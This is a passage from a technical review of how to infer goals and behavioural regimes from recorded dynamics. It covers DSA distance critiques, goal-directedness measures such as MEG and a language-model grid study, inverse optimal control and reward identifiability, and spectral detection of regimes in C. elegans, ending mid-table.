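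Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, looked for the same pattern in 100 agents that learned to control simulated walking, hopping and swimming bodies. Each agent had a *reservoir*, a recurrent network whose connections stay fixed while a separate policy learns to use its activity. They report that the ten best agents had similar dynamics and the ten worst had more varied ones. Unlike in the odour study, the best agents resembled one another in $A$ as well as $B$.

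Mai and Clarke attribute this convergence to the demands of the task. But training cannot have made the reservoirs more alike, because it never changed their connections. Mai and Clarke also found no significant correlation between the reservoirs' structure and the fitted state dynamics. A plausible explanation is that successful agents move in similar ways, which produces similar activity in their reservoirs and therefore similar fits. The fits would then depend on which states the agents visit, as Redman's matrices may too.

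The study also trained each reservoir only once, so even with 100 agents, luck in training could account for some of the differences in performance. Mai and Clarke used ordinary DMDc because the fitting method that Huang and colleagues recommend was numerically unstable on these networks, giving some distances above a million.

### Does the distance measure the right thing?

In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) object to the use of rotations and reflections. They start from *conjugacy*, the standard definition of two systems having the same dynamics. Two systems are conjugate if we can relabel the states of one so that its rule of motion becomes that of the other, as in the earlier example of a device that recorded $e^x$ instead of the agent's position $x$. They argue that we cannot infer from a small DSA distance that two systems are conjugate, or from a large one that they are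 not.

A change of units is enough to show the problem with large distances. Consider

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix describes the same system as the first, with the second variable in units a tenth as large. A rotation or reflection cannot change the overall size of a matrix's entries. This size is about 1.12 for $A_1$ and 0.52 for $A_2$, so the DSA distance is at least 0.6. Rescaling every variable to a common spread would correct this case, but no choice of units can correct for a relabelling that bends the state space.

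Godara and colleagues tested such relabellings on ten versions of the logistic map, a one-variable system whose behaviour ranges from settling at a single point to chaos. They distorted the coordinates by increasing amounts and checked whether the distances between systems kept their original pattern. With DSA, the correlation with the original distances fell below 0.5. Another test used delayed measurements, the setting DSA was designed for. As the distortion increased, the distance between two descriptions of the same system rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8.

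Small distances can also mislead. One of their examples compares systems built from random sequences of two symbols and of three symbols. The two systems' Koopman operators are equivalent under the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation, but the systems have different numbers of repeating sequences, so no relabelling can match them. The equivalence is exact, so a larger dictionary or more data would not remove the problem.

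Their alternative searches over relabellings of the states, works out how each one would transform the observables, and measures how well that transformation matches the two fitted matrices. In the tests with delayed measurements, its distances stayed below about 0.08. The comparison favours this method, however, because Godara and colleagues always gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one. They acknowledge this and say their aim was to isolate the mathematical issue. For two neural networks with hundreds of hidden units, nobody knows which family to search.

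*Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2024) had already made part of this criticism, pointing out that DSA does not guarantee a distance of zero for conjugate systems, and proposed comparing eigenvalues and eigenfunctions instead. A simpler version of DSA, which Huang and colleagues also describe, compares only the eigenvalues. It gives a distance of zero in the example with changed units, but it cannot distinguish different systems with the same eigenvalues.

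There appears to be no published reply to *Beyond DSA*. *InputDSA* partly defends allowing only rotations and reflections, on the grounds that other changes of coordinates alter how easily inputs can move the state. If we want to compare that, the measure should treat a stretched system as different. But Huang and colleagues also motivate their method by appealing to conjugacy, and this defence does not support that appeal.

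For the odour-tracking agents, the criticism changes the interpretation more than the result. All the networks went through the same analysis, so the contrast between the best and worst groups still needs an explanation. The best agents may process odours in the same way. Another possible explanation is that their activations are similar in size, while those of the failed agents vary widely, which would increase the distances between the failed agents even if their dynamics were conjugate.

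## From attractor to objective

Suppose a marble rolls in a shallow bowl whose lowest point is at position 3. Gravity pulls it towards 3 in proportion to its distance from that point, friction slows it in proportion to its speed, and it swings back and forth until it comes to rest. Suppose also that a cart on a flat track has a motor programmed to produce the same acceleration. The marble and the cart obey the same equation, so they have the same eigenvalues, eigenfunctions and basin of attraction, but only the cart has a sensor, a motor and a target that somebody could reprogram.

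As with the bead in syrup, undisturbed trajectories cannot tell the two apart, but several other tests might.

### Disturb, block, move, rewire

The simplest test is to push the system and watch whether it returns. The marble and the cart both return along the same path because the same equation governs their recovery. The test would identify a ball that happened to stop at 3 on a flat floor, because it would not return, but it cannot distinguish the cart from the marble.

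We can also block the path. On a two-dimensional surface, a marble that rolls into a wall stays there, and so does a cart that always drives straight at its target. A cart with a route planner backs away and goes around. This detour is good evidence of a goal, since a marble would have to roll uphill to make it. Getting stuck is weak evidence against a goal, because the agent may plan badly.

Another test is to move the target. Suppose the agent on the line heads for a lamp at position $g$, so that its next position is $(x+g)/2$. If we include the lamp's position in the state, $x-g$ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5. While the lamp stays at 3, we cannot distinguish $x-g$ from $x-3$ in the data. Once we move the lamp to 8, only $x-g$ continues to halve at each step. Moving the lamp would not change where the marble comes to rest, but moving the bowl would. The test shows which object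 the resting point depends on, but we have to guess in advance what to move.

The most demanding test changes what the agent's actions do. Suppose we rewire the controls so that every move goes the opposite way, $x(t+1)=x(t)-u(t)$. If the halving policy stays fixed, the agent goes from 11 to 15, 21 and 30, with an eigenvalue of 1.5. Like a marble on an upturned bowl, it moves away and never adapts. An agent that noticed the change and still wanted to be at 3 would reverse its commands.

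### Comparing two explanations of one record

An observer who cannot intervene can still ask which kind of explanation fits the record better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this question into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal and assume it mostly picks good actions for reaching that goal. They give the two descriptions equal prior odds and update the odds with Bayes' rule.

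A falling stone is better described as a device. If we say it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The marble is probably borderline too, since "roll downhill" is about as short as "get as low as possible".

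Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chooses its move based on the type of cell in front of it and its previous move, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. As an agent, it wants one of the four balloons and takes a best move most of the time, with an unknown error rate. The table gives each description's misfit, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the recorded moves. A lower misfit is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

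| Recorded behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours the agent description over the device description by more than 900 to 1. Both descriptions fit the random path badly, and it gets a 92% probability of being a device only because the device description fits slightly better.

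The verdicts also depend on which agents the calculation includes. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. The device description had a misfit of 64.5 and the agent description 92.1. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent description's misfit fell to 30.3 and the verdict changed from device to agent. The four candidate goals did not include "stay away from walls", so the result for the wall-follower shows only that it was not pursuing a balloon.

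### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe could pass for an agent whose goal is to reduce the flow of water, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. They therefore define an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects.

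Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If we lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and the mouse learns of this, it should start choosing left. The mouse should also switch to left if the ice instead becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

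The same method can distinguish ends from means. Suppose we make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. From trajectories alone, we would have learned only that the mouse settles on the right.

The test works only if the system can learn about each change, for example through repeated trials, and the observer waits until the system has adapted. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and objectives, but they assume that agents respond optimally to every change and that the observer can impose any relationship between the variables.

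A thermostat fails the test because, if we replace its heater with a cooler, it still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning also fail once training has stopped. Kenton and colleagues accept both results and apply the word "agent" to the larger system, which includes the thermostat's designers or the training process. This is consistent but of limited help to someone studying a deployed policy. A frozen policy may still reach a target in a new place, and we cannot tell from its failing the test whether it will.

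### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a candidate utility function $U$, they consider a family of policies $\pi_\beta$ that favour actions with higher expected utility. At $\beta=0$ the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score measures how much better the best member of this family predicts the observed policy $\pi$ than random guessing among $n$ actions does:

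$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\ln\tfrac1n\Big)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over behaviour under $\pi$. Suppose that a mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time, and that $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best fit is $\beta=\ln 2$, which reproduces the 80%. The average log-probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

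An agent whose actions cannot affect $U$ scores zero, even if it reliably drifts to the target. This rules out a bead in syrup whose paddle has no effect on its motion, but it doesn't rule out the marble, because someone has to choose which variables count as decisions. If we treat the marble's direction of roll as a decision and its height as the variable that matters, its behaviour is perfectly predictable and it gets the maximum score.

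MacDermott and colleagues computed MEG in a windy grid world with a goal square and a cliff. In one experiment, the policies were optimal for the world's reward except for a fraction of random moves. With a fraction of 0.1, the score for the true reward was 2.4, while a neural network trained to find the best-fitting utility function reached 26.1. The utility function that best explained the behaviour was therefore not the one that had produced it. A likely reason is that the random moves were as common beside the cliff as elsewhere, whereas an agent pursuing the true reward, which punishes falls heavily, should make few mistakes there.

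Another experiment enlarged the goal from one square to a region extending four squares along each of two sides. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the true reward did.

MEG also has trouble distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence a target only through some intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. This is a limitation for an observer who wants to know the final goal, though they present it as an advantage because evidence of a distant goal should already be visible in the near future. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the environment to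 compute the score, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough.

### A language model in altered grids

Project Telos applies several of these tests to a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They generated 300 grids of various sizes and wall densities. They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal, and compared the model's performance before and after.

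None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just heading for one corner, since that would have failed on the transformed grids. It is weaker evidence that only the goal square mattered, which Arghal and colleagues tested by adding a key.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67% of runs. They suggest that the model may have learned from games that keys bring progress. The key also seemed to lower the success rate in the two-route grid, from 75.5% to 71.4%, but with about 100 runs in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance.

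A record from the original grids alone would not have revealed the pull of the key. This is the main advantage of designed environments, but it also means that the observer has to think of the right distraction. Each of these four methods needs something that a record of positions does not contain:

| Work | What the observer needs besides positions |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | inputs and actions, a model of the environment, a list of candidate goals |
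| Kenton and colleagues | experiments that change what actions do, and time for the system to adapt |
| MacDermott and colleagues | actions, a choice of decision and target variables, the ability to run other policies |
| Arghal and colleagues | redesigned environments, and the model's internal activations for part of the analysis |

### Reading values from departures from passive motion

Once we accept that an agent has a goal, we still have to recover its objective. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces this problem's two names, which come from different fields, to Rudolf Kalman in 1964 (*inverse optimal control*) and Stuart Russell in 1998 (*inverse reinforcement learning*).

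In one family of problems, called *linearly solvable*, the solution is an eigenfunction. Emanuel Todorov introduced these problems, and *Jump Operator Planning* (Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate, 2020) and *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets* (Ha and Choi, 2016) both build on them. The agent directly chooses the probability of each next state instead of choosing among actions. The *passive dynamics* $p(x'\mid x)$ are the probabilities that would apply if the agent did nothing. At each step, the agent incurs a cost $q(x)$ for being in state $x$, plus a control cost equal to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the chosen and passive probabilities, which is zero when they are equal and grows the more they differ.

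Let $v(x)$ be the future cost from $x$ under the best behaviour, relative to the long-run average cost $c$ per step. The equation for $v$ is nonlinear, but it becomes linear if we write it in terms of the *desirability* $z(x)=e^{-v(x)}$:

$$e^{-c}z(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z(x').$$

The sum is the expected value of $z$ one step later, so it is the Koopman operator of the passive (uncontrolled) dynamics applied to $z$. The factor $e^{-q(x)}$ reduces the result in costly states. The desirability is therefore the principal eigenfunction of a cost-weighted Koopman operator, with eigenvalue $e^{-c}$. An operator fitted to the agent's own trajectories generally has different eigenfunctions, because it describes the closed-loop dynamics rather than the passive dynamics.

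The best behaviour multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the state it leads to, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(x'\mid x)=\frac{p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')}{\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,z(y)}.$$

An observer can reverse this step. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms and, without control, would be equally likely to be in either one next. We observe that from either room it goes to the left room with probability 0.8 and the right with 0.2. Dividing observed by passive probabilities gives 1.6 and 0.4, so the desirability $z$ of the left room is four times that of the right. Since $v=-\ln z$, the future cost from the right room is higher by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

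The linear equation then gives the costs of the rooms themselves. In this example they also differ by $\ln 4$, because the agent's next move does not depend on which room it is in. If the left room costs 0 and the right room costs $\ln 4$, the eigenvalue is 0.625 and the average cost is 0.47 per step. Time in the right room accounts for 0.28 of that average and control for 0.19. The control cost equals the score of the mouse that found the cheese 80% of the time, because both measure how far 80/20 is from an even split.

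If the passive probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.2, as they might be on a sloping floor, the same record would imply that the rooms are equally desirable. The marble is the extreme case, because all of its motion is passive and this method would find no preferences in it. The cart's motion looks purposeful only when we compare it with how the cart moves with its motor off.

Solving the inverse problem in this way requires several assumptions:

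- The observer knows the passive dynamics, which a record of pure feedback may not reveal.
- The agent can choose any probabilities for the next state, except that it cannot make a passively impossible move.
- The control cost is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a known weight. Doubling the weight would double the difference between the rooms to $2\ln4$.
- The remaining cost depends only on the state and does not change over time.
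- The agent behaves optimally, and the observer can see its full state.

The assumption that agents can freely choose transition probabilities is strong, because real agents choose actions and cannot control exactly what follows. Ringstrom and colleagues extend the method to state-action pairs, but their equation stays linear only if every action has a deterministic outcome.

### Estimating the value function from data

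With real data, the observer has counts of transitions instead of exact probabilities. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Todorov developed an inverse method for this case in 2010, and Ha and Choi build on it. It looks for the values $v$ that make the recorded transitions most likely, by minimising

$$L(v)=\sum_n a_n v_n+\sum_n b_n\ln\Big(\sum_m P_{nm}e^{-v_m}\Big),$$

where $a_n$ counts arrivals in state $n$, $b_n$ counts departures from it, and $P_{nm}$ is the passive probability of going from $n$ to $m$. The function is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The method also avoids solving a full planning problem for every candidate objective, which many other inverse methods have to do.

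It does not determine the values of states that the data never reach. Ha and Choi partly address this by writing $v$ as a combination of smooth functions built from the passive dynamics, much like the dictionary in extended DMD. They tested the approach on a simulated robot in 25 rooms, arranged in five groups of five, with 2,500 states. They recovered the values and costs almost exactly with 421 functions, and still recovered the preferences between groups of rooms with 25 functions.

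However, the data came from the exact optimal policy and were equivalent to an infinite number of samples. The test shows that a few hundred functions can represent the answer, but it did not cover short records or agents that break the assumptions.

### Recovering cost weights with a Koopman model

*A Data-Driven Approach for Inverse Optimal Control* (Liang, Hao and Mou, 2023) uses a Koopman model when the observer does not know the dynamics. The data are segments of optimal trajectories that include both states and actions. A neural network computes the observables, and a least-squares fit gives one matrix for the observables and another for the actions, as in DMD with control.

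Liang and colleagues assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as squared distance from a target and squared effort, with unknown weights. On an optimal trajectory, no small change to an action can lower the total cost. Writing this condition for every step gives equations that are linear in the weights, so they can be solved by least squares. The equations contain the derivatives of the dynamics, which Liang and colleagues take from the Koopman model.

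Their only test is a simulated pendulum that a motor drives towards the upright position. The true weights were 2 on the squared angle error, 1 on the squared speed and 1 on the squared torque. Larger networks gave better estimates:

| Hidden nodes | Estimated weights | Distance from true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,254 | 1.71, 1.24, 1.05 | 0.382 |
| 1,670 | 1.93, 1.15, 0.92 | 0.183 |
| 2,086 | 1.96, 1.05, 0.98 | 0.070 |

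This is the most direct evidence that a Koopman model can help to recover an objective, but the method was given the goal, because the features already contained the upright position as the target. All the estimates add up to about 4, as the true weights do, so Liang and colleagues presumably fixed the overall scale in advance. They used noise-free data and leave noisy data to future work.

Their proof that the estimates converge to the true weights also has a doubtful step. They infer from the model's accurate predictions along the recorded trajectories that its derivatives are right. A model can predict a trajectory perfectly and still be wrong about what a different action would have done, as with the three environments that fitted the same feedback record. Liang and colleagues assume that the observables and actions vary in enough independent directions to rule this out, but an observer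 cannot count on that when the agent follows a fixed policy.

### Many objectives for one behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of the environment and the policy usually leaves many possible objectives. Take the agent on the line, with the target at 0 and next position $x+u$, and suppose it minimises the sum of $qx^2+ru^2$ over all future steps. The total future cost from $x$ has the form $px^2$, so at each step the agent minimises

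$$qx^2+ru^2+p(x+u)^2.$$

The best action is $u=-px/(r+p)$, and the next position is $rx/(r+p)$. Substituting the best action gives $p^2=q(r+p)$. For $q=r=1$, $p$ is 1.618 and the closed-loop eigenvalue is $1/2.618=0.382$. If $q$ and $r$ are both 10, $p$ is 16.18 and the eigenvalue is again 0.382. Every pair with $q=r$ gives the same behaviour, so an observer can recover at most the ratio $q/r$.

We can solve for that ratio from the eigenvalue $\lambda$:

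$$\frac qr=\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{\lambda}.$$

Kalman's inverse problem was to determine which linear feedback rules are optimal for some quadratic cost, and for which costs. In one dimension, the formula answers both questions. Each eigenvalue between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one positive ratio. The overshooting agent with eigenvalue −0.5 would need a ratio of −4.5, so no cost of this form with positive $q$ and $r$ makes it optimal, even though it settles at its target. Explaining its behaviour as optimal would require a different kind of cost.

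The ratio also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The halving agent's eigenvalue of 0.5 implies a ratio of 0.5 if it plans over the whole future. But we saw earlier that the same policy minimises squared remaining distance plus squared effort over a single step, with equal weights and so a ratio of 1. An observer who does not know the planning horizon therefore cannot tell whether the agent weights distance as much as effort or half as much.

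Uncertainty about the environment has a similar effect, because the three environments that fit the same record with eigenvalue 0.382 imply different costs. If actions move the agent by the intended amount, the ratio is 1. If they move it twice as far and the environment pushes it away from the target, the ratio is about 0.31. If they have no effect, no positive cost on effort can explain why the agent acts.

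All these examples assume a quadratic cost. Without that assumption, the set of possible objectives is much larger. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, point out that an agent that always does nothing is optimal whether its cost is the square or the fourth power of its action, and that a constant cost makes every possible trajectory optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made the same point about rewards in 2000, noting that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

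A constant reward is easy to dismiss as an explanation, but *reward shaping* produces plausible alternatives. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that we can choose any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward for a move from $x$ to $x'$ to

$$R'(x,x')=R(x,x')+\gamma\,\Phi(x')-\Phi(x),$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. In the discounted total, the added terms cancel between successive steps and leave only $-\Phi(x(0))$, which depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does. The best policy therefore stays the same. One agent may receive a reward only when it gets home, and another may receive additional payments for every step that brings it closer, with matching penalties for steps away. If $\Phi$ measures closeness to home in the right way, their optimal behaviour is identical.

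Wang and colleagues therefore set a more modest target. They assume that the observer knows the dynamics, including the randomness, and that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that as the amount of data grows, the recorded behaviour becomes optimal for the recovered cost, and that the weights approach the true ones if only one set of weights fits. They leave the conditions under which only one set fits to future work.

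A recovered cost function can be useful even if it is not unique. On an inverted pendulum, Wang and colleagues found that controllers based on recovered costs performed better in unfamiliar states and under errors in the assumed dynamics than controllers that copied the expert's actions. This suggests that the recovered costs contained information beyond the policy, but the observer in this experiment knew which features mattered.

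### Evidence that narrows the set

Mistakes can be informative if we know how the agent makes them. A perfectly optimal agent that always chooses the left room reveals only that left is better. The agent that chose left 80% of the time let us calculate how much better, because we knew how strongly costs influenced its choices. Without knowing that, we could not have distinguished a large preference with careless choices from a small preference with careful ones.

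It could even mean the opposite preference. MEG gives a utility function and its negative the same score, since an agent that reliably does the worst thing is as predictable as one that reliably does the best. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that choosing the simplest combination of objective and decision rule does not solve this problem, so some assumption about rationality has to come from outside the record.

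Observing the agent in more than one environment also helps to distinguish between costs. We saw that two one-step costs, one using squares and one using fourth powers, both lead the agent on the line to cover half its remaining distance $d$. Suppose we weaken its motor, so that an action $u$ moves it only $u/2$. With squares, the agent minimises $(d-u/2)^2+u^2$ and chooses $u=0.4d$. With fourth powers, it chooses about $0.57d$. A single observation now distinguishes the costs, provided the agent has adapted to the weaker motor. An agent with a frozen policy would still choose $0.5d$, which fits neither cost.

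A general version of this result exists for agents that choose actions with probabilities that depend smoothly on their value. For such an agent, with known discount factor $\gamma$ and known randomness $\tau$ in its choices, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r(s,a)=\tau\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $V$ is the agent's value function and $s'$ the next state. In one environment, any choice of $V$ gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly, so there is one free number per state. A second environment with the same reward adds an equation for every state and action but only one new unknown per state. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

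This works because the reward depends only on the state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, the shaping terms cancel in every environment, so observing the agent in more environments cannot rule them out. Rewards that differ only by these terms lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so an observer can predict the agent without choosing between them.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh obtained a similar result in 2016 for an observer who can design the environments. Arghal and colleagues summarise it as showing that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, but they consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

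An agent's attractor may differ from its goal because the agent has false beliefs. An agent that settles at 3 may want to be at 3, or it may want to be at 5 and have a sensor that reads two units too high. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate beliefs from goals by looking inside a model that moves around a grid. They trained classifiers to reconstruct the map of the grid from the model's activations, and the classifiers identified about 70% to 75% of cells correctly. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal if the reconstructed map had been the true one.

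This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a different goal. But a wrong map makes some wrong moves look right by chance, and Arghal and colleagues do not report how often maps with similar but random errors would do so. They also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its activations. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect on the model's moves, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the map that the classifiers found.

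## Detecting behavioural regimes and switches between them

An agent may pursue one objective through several regimes, as the warehouse robot does when it alternates between fetching goods and charging. A search for attractors would find only one, covering both activities. An observer can separate the activities by looking for groups of states that the robot rarely leaves. The rule of motion, including the probabilities of switching, stays fixed throughout.

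### Slow switching and the second eigenvalue

Suppose that at each step a fetching robot continues to fetch with probability 0.95, and a charging robot continues to charge with probability 0.90. The table of transitions is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.10&0.90\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 1.85 here. One eigenvalue is 1, as for any such table, so the other is 0.85. The *relaxation time* is how long the corresponding term takes to shrink to $1/e$, or about 37%, of its size:

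$$-\frac{1}{\ln 0.85}\approx 6.2\text{ steps}.$$

In the long run, the robot spends a third of its time charging. If we see it charging now, the probability that it is charging six steps later is 0.58, so by then the observation has lost most of its predictive value. The relaxation time is shorter than the average stay in either regime, which is $1/0.05=20$ steps for fetching and 10 for charging, because switches in both directions reduce the dependence on the starting regime.

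Usually the observer does not know which states belong to which activity. Suppose the record contains four cells, two in the aisles and two at the charger, and the robot is equally likely to be in either cell of its current activity. The table for these four cells has eigenvalues 1, 0.85, 0 and 0. The eigenfunction for 0.85 equals 1 in both aisle cells and −2 in both charger cells, so its sign sorts the cells into the two regimes. *Dynamical compartments in stirred tank reactors and Markov state modeling for mixing* (2026) describes the same rule for finding parts of a tank that exchange fluid slowly.

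Regimes of this kind are *almost-invariant sets*. A set is almost invariant if a state drawn at random from it will very probably still be in it one step later. *Discretization of transfer operators using a sparse hierarchical tensor basis* (2008) states a theorem that connects this probability to the eigenvalue. If the sign of the transfer operator's eigenvector for a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ below 1 divides the states into $A^+$ and $A^-$, then

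$$\rho(A^+)+\rho(A^-)=1+\lambda,$$

where $\rho$ is the probability of staying. For the robot, $0.95+0.90=1+0.85$. Since neither probability can exceed 1, neither can be below $\lambda$, and an eigenvalue close to 1 guarantees that both sets are long-lived. The theorem weights states by the size of the eigenvector, however, which may differ from how much time the agent spends in each.

### How many regimes are there?

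With more than two regimes, several eigenvalues lie close to 1. Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad (2024), in *Dynamical systems and complex networks*, simulated a particle in a landscape with four valleys, where random kicks occasionally push it from one valley to another. They divided the landscape into 256 boxes and counted the moves between boxes in a run of 100,000 points. A gap separated four eigenvalues from the rest, and grouping the boxes by the values of the corresponding eigenfunctions recovered the four valleys. They point out that without such a *spectral gap*, a system typically has no well-defined regimes.

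The number of regimes also depends on the time scale. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) gives the example of an animal that switches quickly between two states, more awake and less awake, but slowly between these and sleep. Over short periods the animal has three states, but over longer ones it appears to have only two, awake and asleep.

Cyclic behaviour makes the signs of eigenfunctions harder to use. The transition table for the robot that patrols three rooms in a fixed order has complex eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenfunctions are also complex, so they have no sign. One remedy is to average the transition table with the table for the same process run backwards. For the patrol, the averaged table sends the robot to either of the other two rooms with probability one half. Its eigenvalues are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Only the first is near 1, which is correct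 because the patrol has no slow regimes.

Klus and Djurdjevac Conrad instead combine a step forward with a step back to find *coherent sets*, which are groups of states that stay together even if they move. On the patrol, each room would be a coherent set, because robots that start in different rooms never mix. An observer looking for activities that persist should therefore distinguish coherent sets from almost-invariant sets.

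### Runs and pirouettes

The most detailed test on real behaviour uses the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In *A Markovian dynamics for Caenorhabditis elegans behavior across scales*, Costa, Ahamed and colleagues (2024) analysed videos of 12 worms crawling freely on plates without food. Each video lasted 35 minutes at 16 frames per second. For each frame, they measured the angles along the worm's body, subtracted its overall orientation, and summarised the remaining shape in five numbers. The data therefore described the worm's posture but not its position or heading.

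A single posture does not show whether a worm is crawling forwards or backwards, so Costa and colleagues stacked 11 successive postures, covering about 0.7 seconds, and treated each stack as one state. They chose this length because adding more frames no longer improved prediction. A clustering algorithm then divided the stacks from all the worms into 1,000 *microstates*, and they counted how often a worm went from one microstate to another in 0.75 seconds. From each microstate, a worm reached only about ten others in that time. This left about 10,000 nonzero transition probabilities to estimate out of a possible million, which made the method practical with some 400,000 frames.

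The eigenvalues depend on the *lag*, the interval between the two states in each pair. At very short lags, a worm has usually not left its microstate, so the table is almost the identity matrix and many eigenvalues are close to 1 whether or not the worm has regimes. At lags beyond about five seconds, the next state hardly depends on the starting state, and the remaining eigenvalues mostly reflect noise. At lags in between, the relaxation time $-\tau/\ln\lambda$ is roughly the same for every lag $\tau$, as it should be if the present state determines the odds of what comes next. For the robot, doubling the lag squares the eigenvalue to 0.7225, and the relaxation time is still 6.2 steps. Costa and colleagues used the shortest lag in this intermediate range.

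They also shuffled the order of the microstates, which destroys any slow switching, and recomputed the eigenvalues to see how large they could be by chance. One slow mode stood out from the others, with a relaxation time of 2.68 seconds (95% confidence interval 2.11 to 3.27). About ten faster modes also exceeded the noise level.

At one end of the slow mode, the worms crawled forwards with their bodies fairly straight, and at the other they reversed and turned sharply. Biologists had already identified these activities from worms' paths and named them "runs" and "pirouettes". Costa and colleagues recovered the division without positional data. They split the microstates into two groups at the threshold that maximised the smaller of the two probabilities of staying in the same group, rather than where the eigenfunction changes sign. *Maximally predictive states* (2021) had tested this approach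 on a simulated particle moving between two valleys.

The durations of the runs and pirouettes imply a relaxation time of 3.31 seconds (2.99 to 3.71), consistent with the eigenvalue. These durations also agree with earlier measurements made from the worms' paths. This agreement is good evidence that the regimes are real features of the worms' movement, because the posture data could have produced a slow division unrelated to their paths.

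Costa and colleagues then tested whether the table could predict behaviour in data not used to fit it. They cut each recording into ten segments, fitted the table to seven and simulated the other three, repeating this with 50 random choices of segments. The simulations reproduced how often the worms reversed, turned and switched between runs and pirouettes. They did not reproduce a gradual fall in the rate of pirouettes over the 35 minutes, which is part of the slow adaptation that *Fluctuating landscapes and heavy tails in animal behavior* examines in the same worms.

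To find finer states, Costa and colleagues repeatedly took the regime in which the worms spent most time, restricted the table to it, and divided it using its own slowest eigenfunction. After five further divisions they had seven states:

| Regime | Finer states |
|---|---|
| Run | fast with long body waves; fast with short body waves; slow with a bias towards the back; slow with a bias towards the belly |
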